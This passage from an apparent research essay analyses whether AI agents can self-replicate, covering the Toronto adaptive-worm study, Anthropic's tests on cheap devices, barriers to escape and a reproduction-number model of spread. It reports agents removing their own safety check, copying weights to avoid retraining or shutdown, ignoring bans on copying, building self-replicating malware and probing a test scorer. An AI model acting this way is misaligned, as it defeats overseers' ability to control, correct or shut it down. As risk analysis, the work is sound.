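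A smaller model needs fewer resources to replicate. The chain across four countries used a model with 27 billion parameters, which can in principle run on a high-end consumer graphics card. Watkins doubted that a model as powerful as Anthropic's Mythos could replicate at present, because of the resources it would need, and he may well be right about Mythos.

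## Could copies keep running on hijacked or cheap hardware?

In the laboratory, copies have run on hijacked machines with powerful processors, and a language model has run very slowly on a group of cheap television boxes. But nobody has shown copies spreading on stolen computing power alone, except in short chains like the one across four countries. In the two largest studies of the question, both from 2026, the model that directed the spread ran on the researchers' own servers.

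### Why computing power matters

An ordinary worm needs hardly any computing power, but an AI replicator has to run its model for every decision. A copy can't do anything on a machine that can neither run the model nor connect to another machine that is running it.

A machine with enough memory to hold the model may still run it slowly. Engineers measure the speed in tokens per second, where tokens are the fragments of text a model reads and writes. Low speed is a serious handicap for an agent, which may need hundreds of replies from the model to attack a single machine.

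In October 2025, finding computers to hijack that could run a language model looked like a large obstacle. In issue 432 of his AI research newsletter, *Import AI*, Clark (2025) described prototype malware that used a language model on the victim's own computer. It worked after some human help, but only on machines like a gaming desktop or one of the new PCs with a built-in AI chip. Most computers had neither a model nor a chip that could run one.

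Stolen computing power is attractive because the victims pay for it. An attacker can run another copy of a replicator on hijacked machines at no cost, whereas every new copy on rented servers requires money.

### The Toronto worm

*AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, a June 2026 paper from the University of Toronto and three partner institutions, describes a worm designed to run on hijacked hardware. The worm uses an open-weight model from 2025 that fits on a single graphics processor (GPU) with 80 GB of memory. GPUs are the chips that run most language models. The researchers did not train the model further.

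When the worm captures a machine with a suitable GPU, it installs both the model and the harness. On a weaker machine it installs only the harness, which sends its queries to a captured GPU elsewhere. If that GPU becomes overloaded or disappears, the queries go to another one. A networked camera that can't run the model can therefore still serve as a base for attacks. The copy on the camera depends on other machines, but the worm as a whole could work independently because it controls those machines.

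Much of the worm's ability comes from the harness. It divides each attack into eight phases, checks that one has succeeded before starting the next, and makes the model abandon approaches that keep failing. It also looks up guidance on whatever software the worm has found. The model kept making syntax errors when it tried to install copies, so the researchers wrote tools that do most of the installation and left the model to troubleshoot failures.

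Researchers released the worm 15 times on an isolated network of 33 virtual machines, which imitated a company's Linux servers, Windows computers and small internet-connected devices. Each run started with one agent on one machine and lasted seven days without human direction.

| Stage | Average per run | Share of the 33 machines |
|---|---|---|
| Identified the vulnerability | 31.3 | 95% |
| Gained administrator control | 23.1 | 70% |
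| Started a copy of the worm | 20.4 | 62% |

The researchers say that the worm exploited 73.8% of the network, but 23.1 out of 33 is 70%. Their figure matches 23.1 out of 31.3, so it is apparently the share of identified vulnerabilities that the worm exploited.

The copies reached 5.1 generations on average, and seven in two of the runs. Air and colleagues' longest chain had three. Any single attempt to take over a machine succeeded only 44% of the time. In most of the failures, the model had chosen a suitable attack but written faulty code. The worm still got this far because several copies could try the same machine. If three attempts were independent, the probability of at least one success would be 1 − 0.56³, or 82%. The real attempts weren't independent, because some machines were harder to take over than others, but an unreliable model can spread well if it has time to keep trying.

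The worm took about five days to reach half the network, whereas in 2017 WannaCry, a conventional worm, encrypted hundreds of thousands of computers within days.

Three of the machines had flaws that became public in April and May 2026, after the model's training had ended. The worm gained full control of these machines in 41 of 67 attempts. The researchers supplied published information about the flaws, which for two of the machines included instructions for exploiting them, and the worm turned this into working attacks.

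### Whose processors did the work

The 15 runs didn't test whether the worm could operate on stolen computing power. The researchers had only 30 GPUs and wanted to do all the runs at once, so they put the GPUs in a shared pool that answered every copy's queries. The five machines on each network that stood in for GPU machines had no GPU of their own. When the worm captured one of these machines, it launched more copies of the harness but didn't install the model.

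In these runs, each copy of the worm passed its queries back to the copy that had made it, and so on up the line to the first machine, which sent them to the pool. Switching off the first machine would presumably have cut off all the copies from their model, even though the researchers had designed the worm to avoid a single point of failure.

In a separate test of the missing step, the agent worked on machines with real GPUs and had administrator passwords, so it didn't have to break in. An attempt succeeded if the agent copied the harness across, got the model running on the captured GPU and launched a new agent there. It succeeded in 22 of 32 attempts (69%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 51% to 82%). Launching a copy that relied on the shared pool worked in 30 of the 32.

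The worm can break into machines and usually set up its model on a GPU once it has control, but it never did both in the same run. Air and colleagues' agents did both, but on far fewer machines and against easier targets. Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, introduced the Toronto work in *Import AI 467* with the words "Self-sustaining and self-replicating AI viruses are here". That describes what the design should make possible more than what the main runs demonstrated.

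The pool gives some idea of how much computing power such a worm needs. It provided two GPUs per run, enough for about ten queries at a time, and by the end of the week these were supporting about 20 infected machines. The fixed supply may partly explain why the worm spread at a roughly steady pace before slowing down, since extra copies added no computing power and so couldn't speed it up much. However, the researchers note that a worm starting with a single GPU might have been even slower.

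Suitable GPUs are common. The researchers estimate that 15 to 20 million data-centre GPUs shipped in four years, most of them with at least 80 GB of memory. That is probably a little high, since the revenue and prices they cite imply about 12 to 19 million. A worm can use only the GPUs it can reach and break into. Air and colleagues thought finding such machines would be the main obstacle. The Toronto study doesn't settle this, because every GPU machine in it was on the same network as the worm and had a planted flaw.

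### An easy network and a conspicuous worm

Every machine on the network had at least one planted weakness. None ran antivirus software or intrusion detection, and each could reach all the others. Many of the weaknesses were individually realistic, since criminals have used them in real attacks. But in a real company, the vulnerable machines would be scattered among many better-protected ones. O'Reilly's complaint that the Palisade targets were easy to break into applies here too.

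The Toronto researchers acknowledge these limits but reply that they reflect an immature prototype and don't rule out this kind of threat. That seems right about the model's coding errors, which better models should make less often. The reply is less convincing about the network, because a better model doesn't make careless companies more common, though it might find weaknesses in machines that look secure today.

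Other choices made the worm weaker than a criminal's version might be. The researchers deliberately gave it no means of hiding and didn't tell it to cover its tracks, so it left consistent traces that a monitoring team could look for.

Even so, the worm sometimes did more than the researchers had asked. In two runs, it arranged for its copies to restart if anything stopped them. Several times, it edited its own code to remove a safety check that was preventing new copies from starting. The check was only a backup, and the main containment worked. It ran outside the virtual machines, where the worm couldn't change it.

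In one run, which the researchers left out of their results, they accidentally packaged the test network's administrator passwords with the worm. The worm found the passwords, shared them among its copies and spread rapidly. After 80 hours, the researchers tried to stop every copy but missed one, which still had the passwords and spread through the network again.

### Anthropic's tests on cheap devices

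Data-centre GPUs usually belong to organisations that can afford to guard them. Household devices are often much less secure, but also much less powerful. In October 2026, Zhou and Freeman ran three experiments, with different hardware and different models, to examine whether a replicator could use household devices instead. Much of the confusion about the study comes from treating the three as a single experiment.

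| What they tested | Hardware | Model | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running a model on cheap devices | 15 real Android TV boxes | Gemma 4, 26 billion parameters | It ran at 0.39 tokens a second |
| Setting up inference on unfamiliar hardware | 9 types of hardware | A model with 9 billion parameters | It succeeded on 8 of the 9 |
| Spreading between machines | 8 cloud machines emulating Android devices | GLM-5.2, on a separate server | It reached all 8 in 4 of 5 trials |

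*Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the 15 TV boxes cost about $55 each and had 4 GB of memory. No single box could hold the model, so each ran a piece of it. Together they produced 0.39 tokens a second, so writing 1,000 tokens, or roughly 750 words, would take about 43 minutes. The test was only meant to show whether such hardware could run the model, and no model spread from box to box.

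A much smaller model fits on one cheap device but may be too unreliable to be useful. After reading the study, Saxton gave a model with 1 billion parameters three rules and a list of three household devices it could control. It followed the rules, but then tried to switch on a garage light that wasn't on the list and didn't exist. One evening's test of a very small model is weak evidence about replicators, but an agent that makes this kind of mistake would struggle to take over other devices.

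For the spreading experiment, Zhou and Freeman built a firewalled network of eight machines and planted a worm on one. The worm had to find the other machines, copy itself to them and set up a working AI model on each. GLM-5.2, a large model from the Chinese company Z.ai, was the only open-weight model they tested that completed every step. Models with 30 billion parameters or fewer could do many of the steps separately but made mistakes when combining them.

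The Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026) explains that the emulated devices were too small to run GLM-5.2, so it directed the copying from a separate server. The models it installed must have been smaller, and the smaller models in the study couldn't complete the process. The copies therefore depended on GLM-5.2 and probably couldn't have spread any further without it. The copies of Qwen that Claude agents installed had a similar but less severe limitation, because Qwen could sometimes replicate by itself.

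The devices also accepted commands without a login, so the worm didn't have to break in. For this reason, Zhou and Freeman call their result an upper bound on real-world success.

Another of their results suggests that small models could get better at replicating as they spread. When the models left notes for later copies, their success rate at the setup task rose from 45% in the first generation to up to 84% in later ones. The weights hadn't changed, but the later copies had better instructions, which a replicator could pass on in a tiny text file.

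### Why the numbers might double only every few days

Zhou and Freeman expect that a replicator on such devices would be slow, with the number of infected devices doubling every few days. Slow inference could account for much of this. Suppose the model has to write 10,000 tokens to capture and set up one more TV box. A group of 15 boxes running one copy of the model writes about 34,000 tokens a day, so it could capture three or four boxes daily. A second copy needs another 15 boxes, which would take about four and a half days to capture. Reading would add more time, since an agent has to process the output of every command it runs.

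A difference of a few days in doubling time greatly changes the number of copies. Starting from one copy, a population that doubled every three days would reach about 1,000 in 30 days and a million in 60. One that doubled every seven days would reach only about 20 in 30 days and 380 in 60.

These figures assume that no copies disappear. Whether a real population would grow depends on its reproduction number, R, which is the average number of working copies that one copy produces before somebody removes it. If each copy makes new ones at a steady rate of *b* per day, and none disappear, the population doubles every ln 2 / *b* days. A doubling time of three days therefore means that *b* is about 0.23, or one new copy every 4.3 days. If copies last *L* days on average, then:

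R = *b* × *L*

The population grows only if R is above 1, so in this example the average copy would have to last longer than 4.3 days.

Copies might be hard to keep running on household devices. People unplug their televisions, and without spares, a model split across 15 devices needs all of them on at once. If each device were on 95% of the time, independently of the others, all 15 would be on only 46% of the time. Spares would help, but the replicator would then have to capture more devices for each working copy.

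### The argument over Anthropic's study

Gregory Kurtzer, who founded the operating system Rocky Linux and runs the software company CIQ, dismissed the study the day after it came out. He objected that the researchers' own software had launched the AI programs, and that the researchers had told the programs to spread and deliberately left the target machines open. He wrote that the experiment was "engineered to succeed" and still hadn't demonstrated its headline claim. According to The Dispute Index, the AI researcher Ravid Shwartz-Ziv and Brandon Vigliarolo of The Register made similar objections, while Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton business school, took the study as a reminder to watch for capability thresholds.

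Kurtzer is right that nothing in the spreading experiment required hacking, and that no small model replicated from start to finish. His point that the models were told to spread matters less, since a criminal who released a replicator would also tell it to spread. Zhou and Freeman conceded in the study itself that "we don't yet have a full rogue replicator". The remaining disagreement is mostly about their forecast that small models would match GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026. Even if that forecast is correct, a small model would still have to get into password-protected devices and run fast enough on them to be useful.

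### Other sources of computing power

Many ordinary computers, more powerful than a TV box but less powerful than a data-centre GPU, can run a useful model. *Running Gemma 4 26B at 5 tokens/sec on a 13-year-old Xeon* (Findley, 2026) describes running a version of the same Gemma model on an old storage server with no GPU. The server cost less than $300 and generated 5.2 tokens a second, about 13 times as fast as Anthropic's 15 TV boxes, which cost about $825 together. This speed was possible partly because the model uses only about 4 billion of its 26 billion parameters for each token. The server still processed input slowly, at 16 tokens a second, so an agent running on it would need about ten minutes to take in 10,000 tokens of command output.

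Getting the model to run there took the kind of skill that Zhou and Freeman tested on their nine types of hardware. The inference software relied on processor instructions that didn't exist when the server's chips were made. Findley first tried a free AI model, which came close to a solution but got stuck, and then handed its work to Claude. A replicator would have to solve such problems without a person to notice that one model was stuck and bring in a better one.

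A copy could also avoid running a model itself. The essay *personality self replicators* considers agents like OpenClaw, whose identity is stored in text files of about 50 KB. Those files are about 270,000 times smaller than a 13.5 GB model and would fit on almost any device. But an agent that copied only its files would depend on a model running elsewhere, as CLOSEDQUORUM does.

A worm could use both captured GPUs and stolen accounts. The Toronto researchers deliberately kept their worm from using any hosted-model accounts it found on captured machines, but they warn that a future worm might use them. It could then switch to stolen accounts if it lost its last GPU, and fall back on captured GPUs if the providers closed the accounts.

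## What has kept replication inside the laboratory?

The open-weight models and harnesses that Air and colleagues used to produce self-copying agents are free to download. As far as anyone knows, nobody has released such an agent, and no AI system has started copying itself without being asked. There are six main explanations, and some apply only to certain replicators, such as those built on hosted models.

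### The strongest models run on guarded servers

If guarded weights are what prevent replication, agents built on hosted models may break out, but they should stop when the company cuts them off. This happened in July 2026, when the control script on Hugging Face's servers became useless once OpenAI stopped its agents. The Fudan researchers tested mainly open-weight models in *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* because hosted models depend on the provider's server.

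Size makes the strongest models harder to steal. Some are thought to have more than 5 trillion parameters, according to Nolan. At one byte per parameter, a 5-trillion-parameter model would take up 5,000 GB. Sending it at 1 gigabit per second would take about 11 hours, and just holding it in memory would take 63 processors with 80 GB each.

The explanation still holds for these models, though the guard isn't perfect. OpenAI's agents took over part of the company's own cloud on 19 July. METR's finding that models could run small rogue deployments came from a study of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, according to Wiblin. An escaped agent might not need its original weights. Air and colleagues suggest that it could switch to another model or train a smaller model to imitate a larger one (distillation).

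But guarded weights can't explain why the July agents didn't install another model. They ran code on 41 machines at a company that distributes open-weight models, but OpenAI doesn't report that they installed any. The machines may have been unsuitable, or the agents may have had no use for a copy.

### Open-weight models are weaker

This explanation predicts that open-weight models can do the individual steps of replication but fail to complete the whole process. That was a fair description until early 2026, but it is now wrong for easy targets with powerful processors, where Qwen3.6-27B succeeded in a third of its attempts.

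Open-weight models have also caught up quickly at hacking. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that Z.ai's GLM-5.3 can build complete software attacks without human help. Anthropic had announced the first model with this ability, Claude Mythos Preview, only five months earlier and had limited access to it, whereas anyone can download GLM-5.3. In simulated tests, simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards 64% to 100% of the time. Fasano and colleagues work at Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, but a US government centre that tests AI models also rated GLM-5.3 highly for its cyber abilities.

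Some of the remaining failures have more to do with the harness than the model. When Qwen3.5-122B attacked its first target, it gained full control in 30 runs, but it started the second agent, which was supposed to do the copying, in only 15 of those. A better harness could probably prevent many of these failures. Air and colleagues cite work by the security company AISLE, which found that small open-weight models with well-designed harnesses can match leading models on some hacking tasks.

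The explanation still holds for cheap devices. In Zhou and Freeman's spreading experiment, GLM-5.2 installed a model with only 8 billion parameters, according to *Claude团队又搞事* by the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻. No model that small has yet completed the process. Zhou and Freeman forecast that small models would catch up with GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026, assuming these models keep improving at their past rate. The Dispute Index notes that Zhou and Freeman call this a rough estimate.

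### Computing power costs money or has to be stolen

Air and colleagues estimate that renting one processor that can run Qwen3.6-27B costs $1 to $2 an hour. A copy on rented hardware would therefore have to earn $24 to $48 a day to keep running, and it would need an account with a provider that may ask for identification.

No model passed the identity checks in the *RepliBench* tests of early 2025. BABL AI's *UK Report Warns Frontier AI Capabilities Are Advancing Faster Than Safety Safeguards* describes growing success since then, in controlled tests, both at passing such checks and at obtaining computing power. But the AI Security Institute built RepliBench with simulated payment and cloud services where it could, and these don't review suspicious accounts after they are opened, as a real company's fraud department might.

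If the need for money and identification is the obstacle, we would expect replicators to steal computing power. The breakouts of 2026 fit this prediction, since OpenAI's agents took over a Modal customer's container instead of paying for one. But while a relay program can run on almost any computer, a capable model needs suitable GPUs, which Air and colleagues say only a small share of the servers exposed to the internet have. That share should grow as companies install more GPUs and capable models need less hardware.

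### Real networks are patched and watched

Test targets are much easier than most company networks, but agents running the strongest models have also succeeded outside the laboratory. In 2026, they broke into Hugging Face and an Australian government portal, neither of which had agreed to be a target. Nobody has published a comparable test of open-weight models on defended networks.

Ordinary worms also show that many real machines are badly defended. NadMesh was spreading unattended in July 2026, and it targeted AI services in particular, some of which presumably run on machines with GPUs. A replicator doesn't need to defeat a well-run security team if it can find enough neglected machines powerful enough to run its model.

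Defences limit how long an intruder stays. Hugging Face removed the agents within two days of their first commands on its servers. Each copy takes less than an hour, so two days could be long enough to make many, but only if suitable machines were nearby.

AI is helping both attackers and defenders. Fasano and colleagues report that trusted defenders used Claude Mythos Preview to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software before attackers had similar models. Finding a vulnerability protects a machine only after the software's maker fixes it and the machine's owner installs the fix, which some owners never do.

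### Criminals have cheaper tools

A conventional worm needs no GPU, takes up little space and costs almost nothing per copy. Criminals choosing sensibly would therefore use AI only where it saves them work, and would rent or steal access to hosted models instead of putting weights on every victim's machine. The criminal malware of 2026 fits this pattern well. CLOSEDQUORUM queries hosted models for its next step, and VOLTA uses models to rank its victims' assets. Nobody has reported criminal malware that spreads with its own model.

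The computing power in hijacked household devices is worth little. Kimwolf, a botnet made up largely of cheap TV boxes and routers, infected more than two million devices at its peak. 华尔街见闻 reports an estimate by Zhou and Freeman that two million devices, working in groups of 15, could run about 133,000 copies of a model. Together, the copies would produce text about as fast as 40 H100s, a common data-centre GPU. Air and colleagues put the price of two H100s at $5 to $8 an hour, so renting 40 would cost roughly $2,400 to $3,800 a day, or less than a fifth of a cent a day per hijacked device. The estimate may be too high, because it assumes a total of 80,000 tokens a second, while the speed measured on the TV boxes would give about 52,000.

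A model is more valuable in a targeted attack on a company, where it could do hours of a skilled person's work for much less money, at $5 to $8 an hour for hardware. But the attacker doesn't need the model to copy itself, because it can attack any number of victims from one rented server. That is simpler to set up and leaves the attacker in control. Watkins told Live Science that attackers who use AI are a more immediate worry than AI systems "roaming the internet" on their own.

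Replication benefits a criminal because the victims pay for the computing power and there is no central server for the police to seize or account for a provider to close. It should therefore become more attractive if providers get better at detecting misuse and closing accounts. GPU servers would be much more useful to a replicator than TV boxes, although a criminal who controls a GPU server can make money from it in other ways, such as mining cryptocurrency.

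These calculations apply only to people who want to make money. A spy agency might spend a lot of money to keep its access to a network that defenders were trying to clean. Somebody might also release a replicator out of curiosity or for attention. In 1988, a graduate student wrote the first worm to spread widely on the internet and made no money from it.

### AI systems have had little reason to try

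Perhaps capable AI systems haven't copied themselves because nothing they were trying to do required it. If so, they should rarely do it unless someone tells them to or puts them in a situation where copying helps. The evidence mostly fits this explanation. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) reports no evidence of spontaneous attempts, even though models had become much better at the institute's replication tests.

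The experiments in which models did copy themselves began with threats of replacement or retraining. Air and colleagues summarise two from 2024. In one, by Meinke and colleagues, leading models sometimes tried to copy their weights to outside servers after learning that they would be replaced. In the other, by Greenblatt and colleagues, Claude 3 Opus was trained on documents indicating that Anthropic would retrain it to comply with harmful requests. It exfiltrated its weights in 35% to 80% of trials, compared with 0.5% in a control condition. These models are old, but the large difference shows how much the behaviour depended on the situation.

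#### The Fudan prompts

The Fudan researchers tested an agent built on Qwen2.5-72B with two prompts about staying in operation. They describe one successful run for each prompt but give no success rates.

In the first case, researchers told the agent to prevent anyone from stopping its program. The agent set up a background service that restarted the program whenever it stopped, and this worked when the researchers tried to shut it down. The agent was following an instruction, and it did not copy itself to another machine.

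The other prompt told the agent to analyse a file about a planned upgrade, keep the system running and preserve its ongoing processes. It never mentioned copying. According to the file, the upgrade would permanently shut down the agent's version. The agent reasoned that this would interrupt its work, and copied itself to another machine. The researchers accurately call this self-exfiltration without explicit instructions, but the agent had been told to keep the system running. The file also gave the risk of self-replication as the reason for the upgrade, so the agent had already encountered the idea.

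#### Copying under pressure

The largest study of unprompted copying is *Dive into the Agent Matrix* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025), from the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory. It tested 21 models as agents that managed a service on a cluster, a group of computers that work together. An earlier report from the laboratory, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), used a similar design. Neither study instructed the agents to copy themselves.

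Zhang and colleagues gave each model ten trials at each of two tasks. In one, the agent's service was receiving more requests than it could handle, and the agent had to get it back to normal. In the other, an automatic process kept shutting down parts of the service, and the agent had to keep it available.

In the study's overload task, all 13 model set-ups in the main results made copies in at least 70% of their trials. Air and colleagues describe the result as over half of the models attempting to replicate, but the "over 50%" refers to models with a marked tendency to copy without restraint, which the study measured mainly by whether they made more copies than the task needed. Claude Sonnet 4 made 20 copies in ten overload trials, or two per trial, which was enough for the task, while Qwen2.5-72B made 66.

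Copying in these tests is weak evidence of a model's inclinations, because a human engineer would normally start more copies of an overloaded service too. In the shutdown task, the researchers counted the job as complete only if the agent moved its service to a new, separate installation, so the agent had to "escape" to succeed. Every agent had permission to manage the cluster. The Claude and GPT models ran elsewhere, so their copies contained no weights.

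The excess copies are more worrying, particularly in the shutdown task. Claude Sonnet 4 made too many copies in 90% of its shutdown trials and in none of its overload trials. But it could have been making spares, which is a sensible precaution when something keeps shutting copies down.

The researchers also tried forbidding four models to use the cluster's resources during the overload task.

| Model | Trials with copying, no ban | With the ban | With the ban and a threat of shutdown |
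|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 9 of 10 | 2 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Qwen3-32B, without its reasoning mode | 10 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 9 of 10 |

Zhang and colleagues write that the Claude models obeyed the ban on copying, but their own figures show that Claude Sonnet 4 ignored it every time. They also conclude that the threat of shutdown can make a model disregard limits to preserve itself. That conclusion rests mainly on o4-mini, which copied itself in one more trial than before and made too many copies in two trials instead of none. Such small differences could easily be chance. The models that ignored the ban did so without any threat, so the study is better evidence that some models put the task ahead of a restriction than that they want to survive.

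#### Do the experiments suggest the behaviour they find?

An objection to all these experiments is that they lead the model to the result. The researchers give it a goal, an obstacle and a convenient way to copy itself, and leave it little else to do. Training data also includes many stories in which an AI escapes to avoid being switched off, so the model may be continuing a familiar plot. If so, its behaviour might not carry over to ordinary work.

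This is a strong objection to using the success rates to estimate how often models would copy themselves in normal use. The low rate in Greenblatt's control condition and the absence of spontaneous attempts at UK AISI support it. But the behaviour can still do harm, because a copy made by a model that is playing a part runs just as well as any other, and real workplaces also contain goals, obstacles and notices about upgrades. Claude Mythos 5 often reasoned that its targets were simulated, and in July it acted against real people.

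#### What the Hugging Face agents wanted

Evidence from the Hugging Face attack largely avoids this problem, because nobody designed the test to be about survival. The agents most often joined the attack to learn about the test's scorer. Greenblatt reports that others joined to get the answers to particular tasks, or to get credentials and infrastructure that the agents could share.

Some agents gave up their own runs to help find out how the scorer behaved. Agents set traps that would send information back to the message board, then recruited "sacrificial" agents to end their runs early and trigger the traps. An agent that cared mainly about continuing to exist would be unlikely to volunteer.

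An agent's written reasoning may not reveal everything that drives it. Still, hundreds of agents had days of access to outside computers, and neither OpenAI's report nor Greenblatt's summary describes any of them trying to keep itself running there. They did collect credentials and shared infrastructure because these helped with the test. A similar agent might copy itself if that helped with its task.

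Waseem Ahmed, an engineer, interpreted the UK AISI incident similarly. He told SecurityBrief UK that the agent "did not turn evil" and that its deception was a by-product of pursuing its assigned goal.

#### Copying as a means to something else

Copying itself can help an agent achieve some other goal. Air and colleagues cite the long-standing argument that an agent with a long task does better if it survives, controls more resources and is harder to shut down. Companies are training models to work on longer tasks, and OpenAI had trained the main model in the July attack to persist.

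An Anthropic experiment from 2026 shows how an ordinary task can produce such a reason. According to SecurityWeek's *Conflicting Test Goals Pushed Claude Agents to Deploy Self-Replicating Malware*, researchers told three copies of the same Claude model to rewrite a shared program, each in a different programming language. ThaiCERT's *Researchers Find AI Agents Creating Malware to Attack Each Other*, apparently about the same experiment, adds that no agent knew about the others. When the agents noticed conflicting changes, they began to attack one another. Within four hours, they had made self-replicating malware. They also disabled user accounts, stopped programs the others were using and tried to hide malicious code.

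Neither account mentions copying the model itself, so this wasn't AI replication. But the agents chose self-spreading software to finish a programming job, though nobody had told them to spread or threatened to shut them down. SecurityWeek reports that Anthropic designed the experiment to mirror behaviour it had already seen in real use. The researchers set up the conflict, so the objection about leading the model partly applies, although conflicting jobs are common in real companies.

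An agent built on an open-weight model could respond to a conflict like this by also copying its own weights, if it had access to suitable machines. Nobody has reported this, and testing for it would be a natural next experiment.

The lack of a motive helps explain why no AI system has started replicating by itself, but not why no person has made one do it, because a person's instruction would supply the motive.

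### Which barriers are weakening fastest

Nobody has used a common scale to measure how fast these barriers are weakening. The ranking below, from fastest to slowest, is a judgement based on changes in 2025 and 2026.

| Barrier | Replicators it holds back | Recent change |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Open-weight models are weaker | Those built on open-weight models | Some now replicate on easy targets, and GLM-5.3 builds complete attacks |
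| 2. Computing power is hard to get | All | Capable models need less hardware, and GPUs are spreading |
| 3. AI systems have little reason to copy themselves | Those that start on their own | Agents are more persistent, and some have made self-replicating malware unasked |
| 4. Criminals have cheaper tools | Those released for profit | Criminals use more AI, but still gain little from copying it |
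| 5. Real networks are patched and watched | All | Attackers and defenders both have better models |
| 6. The strongest weights are guarded | Those built on hosted models | Agents have reached sensitive systems, but no theft is known |

Computing power ranks below model ability because hardware spreads more slowly than software. A better open-weight model is available everywhere on the day of its release, but before it can copy itself to a machine capable of running it, someone has to buy that machine, connect it and leave it open to attack.

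Motive's place in this order is the least certain. It would come first if we considered only whether a person could supply one, since that takes a single instruction. But nobody has a good measurement of how often AI systems acting on their own would try to replicate, and the agents in the 2026 incidents were determined to finish tasks rather than to survive.

Guarded weights come last because the companies can tighten their own security, as OpenAI did after the July attack. Someone who wanted to release a replicator built on an open-weight model in December 2026 would probably have the most trouble finding enough poorly defended machines with suitable GPUs.

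## Why could the change be abrupt?

A single case could end the pre-harm status, even if it involved only two copies and both were gone by the next morning. Whether it stayed that small would depend on the reproduction number, R, which is the average number of working copies that each copy makes. Growth becomes possible when R is above 1, and a modest gain in ability could raise R above that level.

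### The threshold

When R is below 1, each generation of copies is smaller on average than the last, so the lineage (the first copy and all its descendants) dies out. When R is above 1, the lineage can grow exponentially. If R stays constant, generation *g* has R^*g* copies on average. At an R of 0.9, the 50th generation averages 0.005 copies, so the lineage has almost certainly died out by then. At an R of 1.1, the 50th generation averages 117 copies.

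Suppose that a copy has to complete eight steps to make another, which is the number of milestones that Air and colleagues tracked. Each step succeeds with the same probability *s*, and the copy gets four attempts before somebody removes it. One attempt then succeeds with probability *p* = *s*^8, and:

R = 4 × *s*^8

| Chance of success per step | Chance of completing all eight | R | Chance that the lineage dies out | Time to reach 100,000 copies |
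|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 17% | 0.67 | Certain | Never |
| 84% | 25% | 0.99 | Certain | Never |
| 85% | 27% | 1.09 | 79% | 314 days |
| 90% | 43% | 1.72 | 17% | 50 days |
| 95% | 66% | 2.65 | 1% | 28 days |

The last column assumes that the population in the 90% row doubles every three days and that generations are the same length in every row.

R, the average number of new copies each copy makes, reaches 1 when each step succeeds about 84% of the time. Raising that rate from 80% to 90% multiplies R by 2.6 because the gain compounds over eight steps, though it might look unremarkable to someone testing the steps one at a time. When R is below 1, a lineage produces 1/(1 − R) copies on average, counting the first, which is about three at 80% a step. At 90%, R is above 1 and the same replicator could reach 100,000 copies.

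The lack of a documented case is weak evidence about how far below the threshold today's replicators are, because a replicator would die out, probably unnoticed, whether its R was 0.1 or 0.9.

A lineage can still die out by chance when R is above 1. At 90% a step, the first copy fails in all four attempts 11% of the time, and even if it succeeds, its descendants may all fail. Let *q* be the chance that the whole lineage dies out. For that to happen, each attempt must either fail or produce a copy whose own lineage dies out, so if the attempts are independent:

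*q* = (1 − *p* + *p* × *q*)^4

When *p* is 43%, the chance that a lineage dies out, *q*, is about 17%. If the replicator were released twice, both lineages would die out only 3% of the time. Luck matters much more just above the threshold. With an 85% chance of success at each step, nearly four in five lineages die out.

A population that doubles every three days grows from one copy to 100,000 in about 50 days. On day 25 it would have about 320 copies, and half of the 100,000 would appear in the last three days. The three-day figure is an illustration, in line with the doubling time of days that Zhou and Freeman expect on cheap devices. A population just above the threshold would grow much more slowly and could take most of a year to reach the same size. Spread becomes possible once AI systems cross the threshold, and further gains in ability determine whether it takes months or weeks.

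### How close the laboratory results come

Real steps vary in difficulty. Nearly all of Qwen3.6-27B's failures in the Palisade study occurred at two steps, gaining control of the target and starting the model. If Qwen3.6-27B completed each of these steps 90% of the time, its overall success rate would rise from 33% to about 78%.

Agents' uneven ability across the steps of replication makes a jump more likely. One or two weak steps can hold back an agent that does everything else well. A new model or a better harness that fixes those steps raises the success rate of the whole process at once, even if no other ability improves.

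At a success rate of one in three, a copy of Qwen3.6-27B needs three attempts on average to produce another. Its R would therefore pass 1 if each copy found and attacked more than three machines like Palisade's before somebody removed it. Each attempt takes up to an hour, so on a network full of such machines a copy might need to last only about three hours. Qwen3.5-122B, whose success rate had fallen to 6% by the third hop, would need about 16 machines.

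On easy targets, at least one open-weight model is probably good enough already. Nobody has measured how many suitable machines a copy could find on the real internet, or how long it would last while looking for them. If a typical copy finds only one suitable machine, a success rate of 33% gives an R (the average number of new copies each copy makes) of 0.33, and even a model that always succeeded would only just reach 1.

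### What the simple model leaves out

The example treats a copy's four attempts as independent, but they may succeed or fail together. One copy might land on a neglected network where everything is open, and another on a company network where nothing is. In the extreme case, each copy would succeed either four times or not at all, with the same average number of successes. At a 90% success rate per step, R would still be 1.72, but the chance that the lineage dies out would rise from 17% to 64%. Most releases would then fail even though the replicator was well above the threshold, and the rest would grow unusually fast at first.

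The model also assumes that every copy is as capable as its parent. In the Palisade study, success rates fell from one hop to the next, though the targets also differed. Copies might instead get better. The essay *personality self replicators* argues that once agents of this kind are spreading, evolution could make the threat escalate quickly. This could happen without any change to the weights, because copies that inherit better notes, instructions or harness settings would leave more descendants and pass the improvements on.

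In Zhou and Freeman's experiment, the notes raised success at the set-up task from 45% to as much as 84%, which suggests how large this effect could be. Suppose this task is one of the eight steps and the other seven each succeed 90% of the time. With four attempts, R is 0.86 at the lower rate and 1.61 at the higher one. A lineage that was going to die out could therefore cross the threshold on its own, without a better model, if it lasted long enough to write good notes.

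Exponential growth also requires each new copy to add its own computing power. A real replicator would probably slow down if it captured many weak devices but few machines able to run its model. The worm in *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* may have slowed down because its pool of GPUs was fixed.

Finally, each copy could get fewer attempts once defenders know what to look for. If they removed copies twice as fast, so that each had two attempts instead of four, R in the 90% row would drop from 1.72 to 0.86. That is below the threshold of 1, so a fast response could end an outbreak that had already started to grow.

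### A release of weights is sudden and permanent
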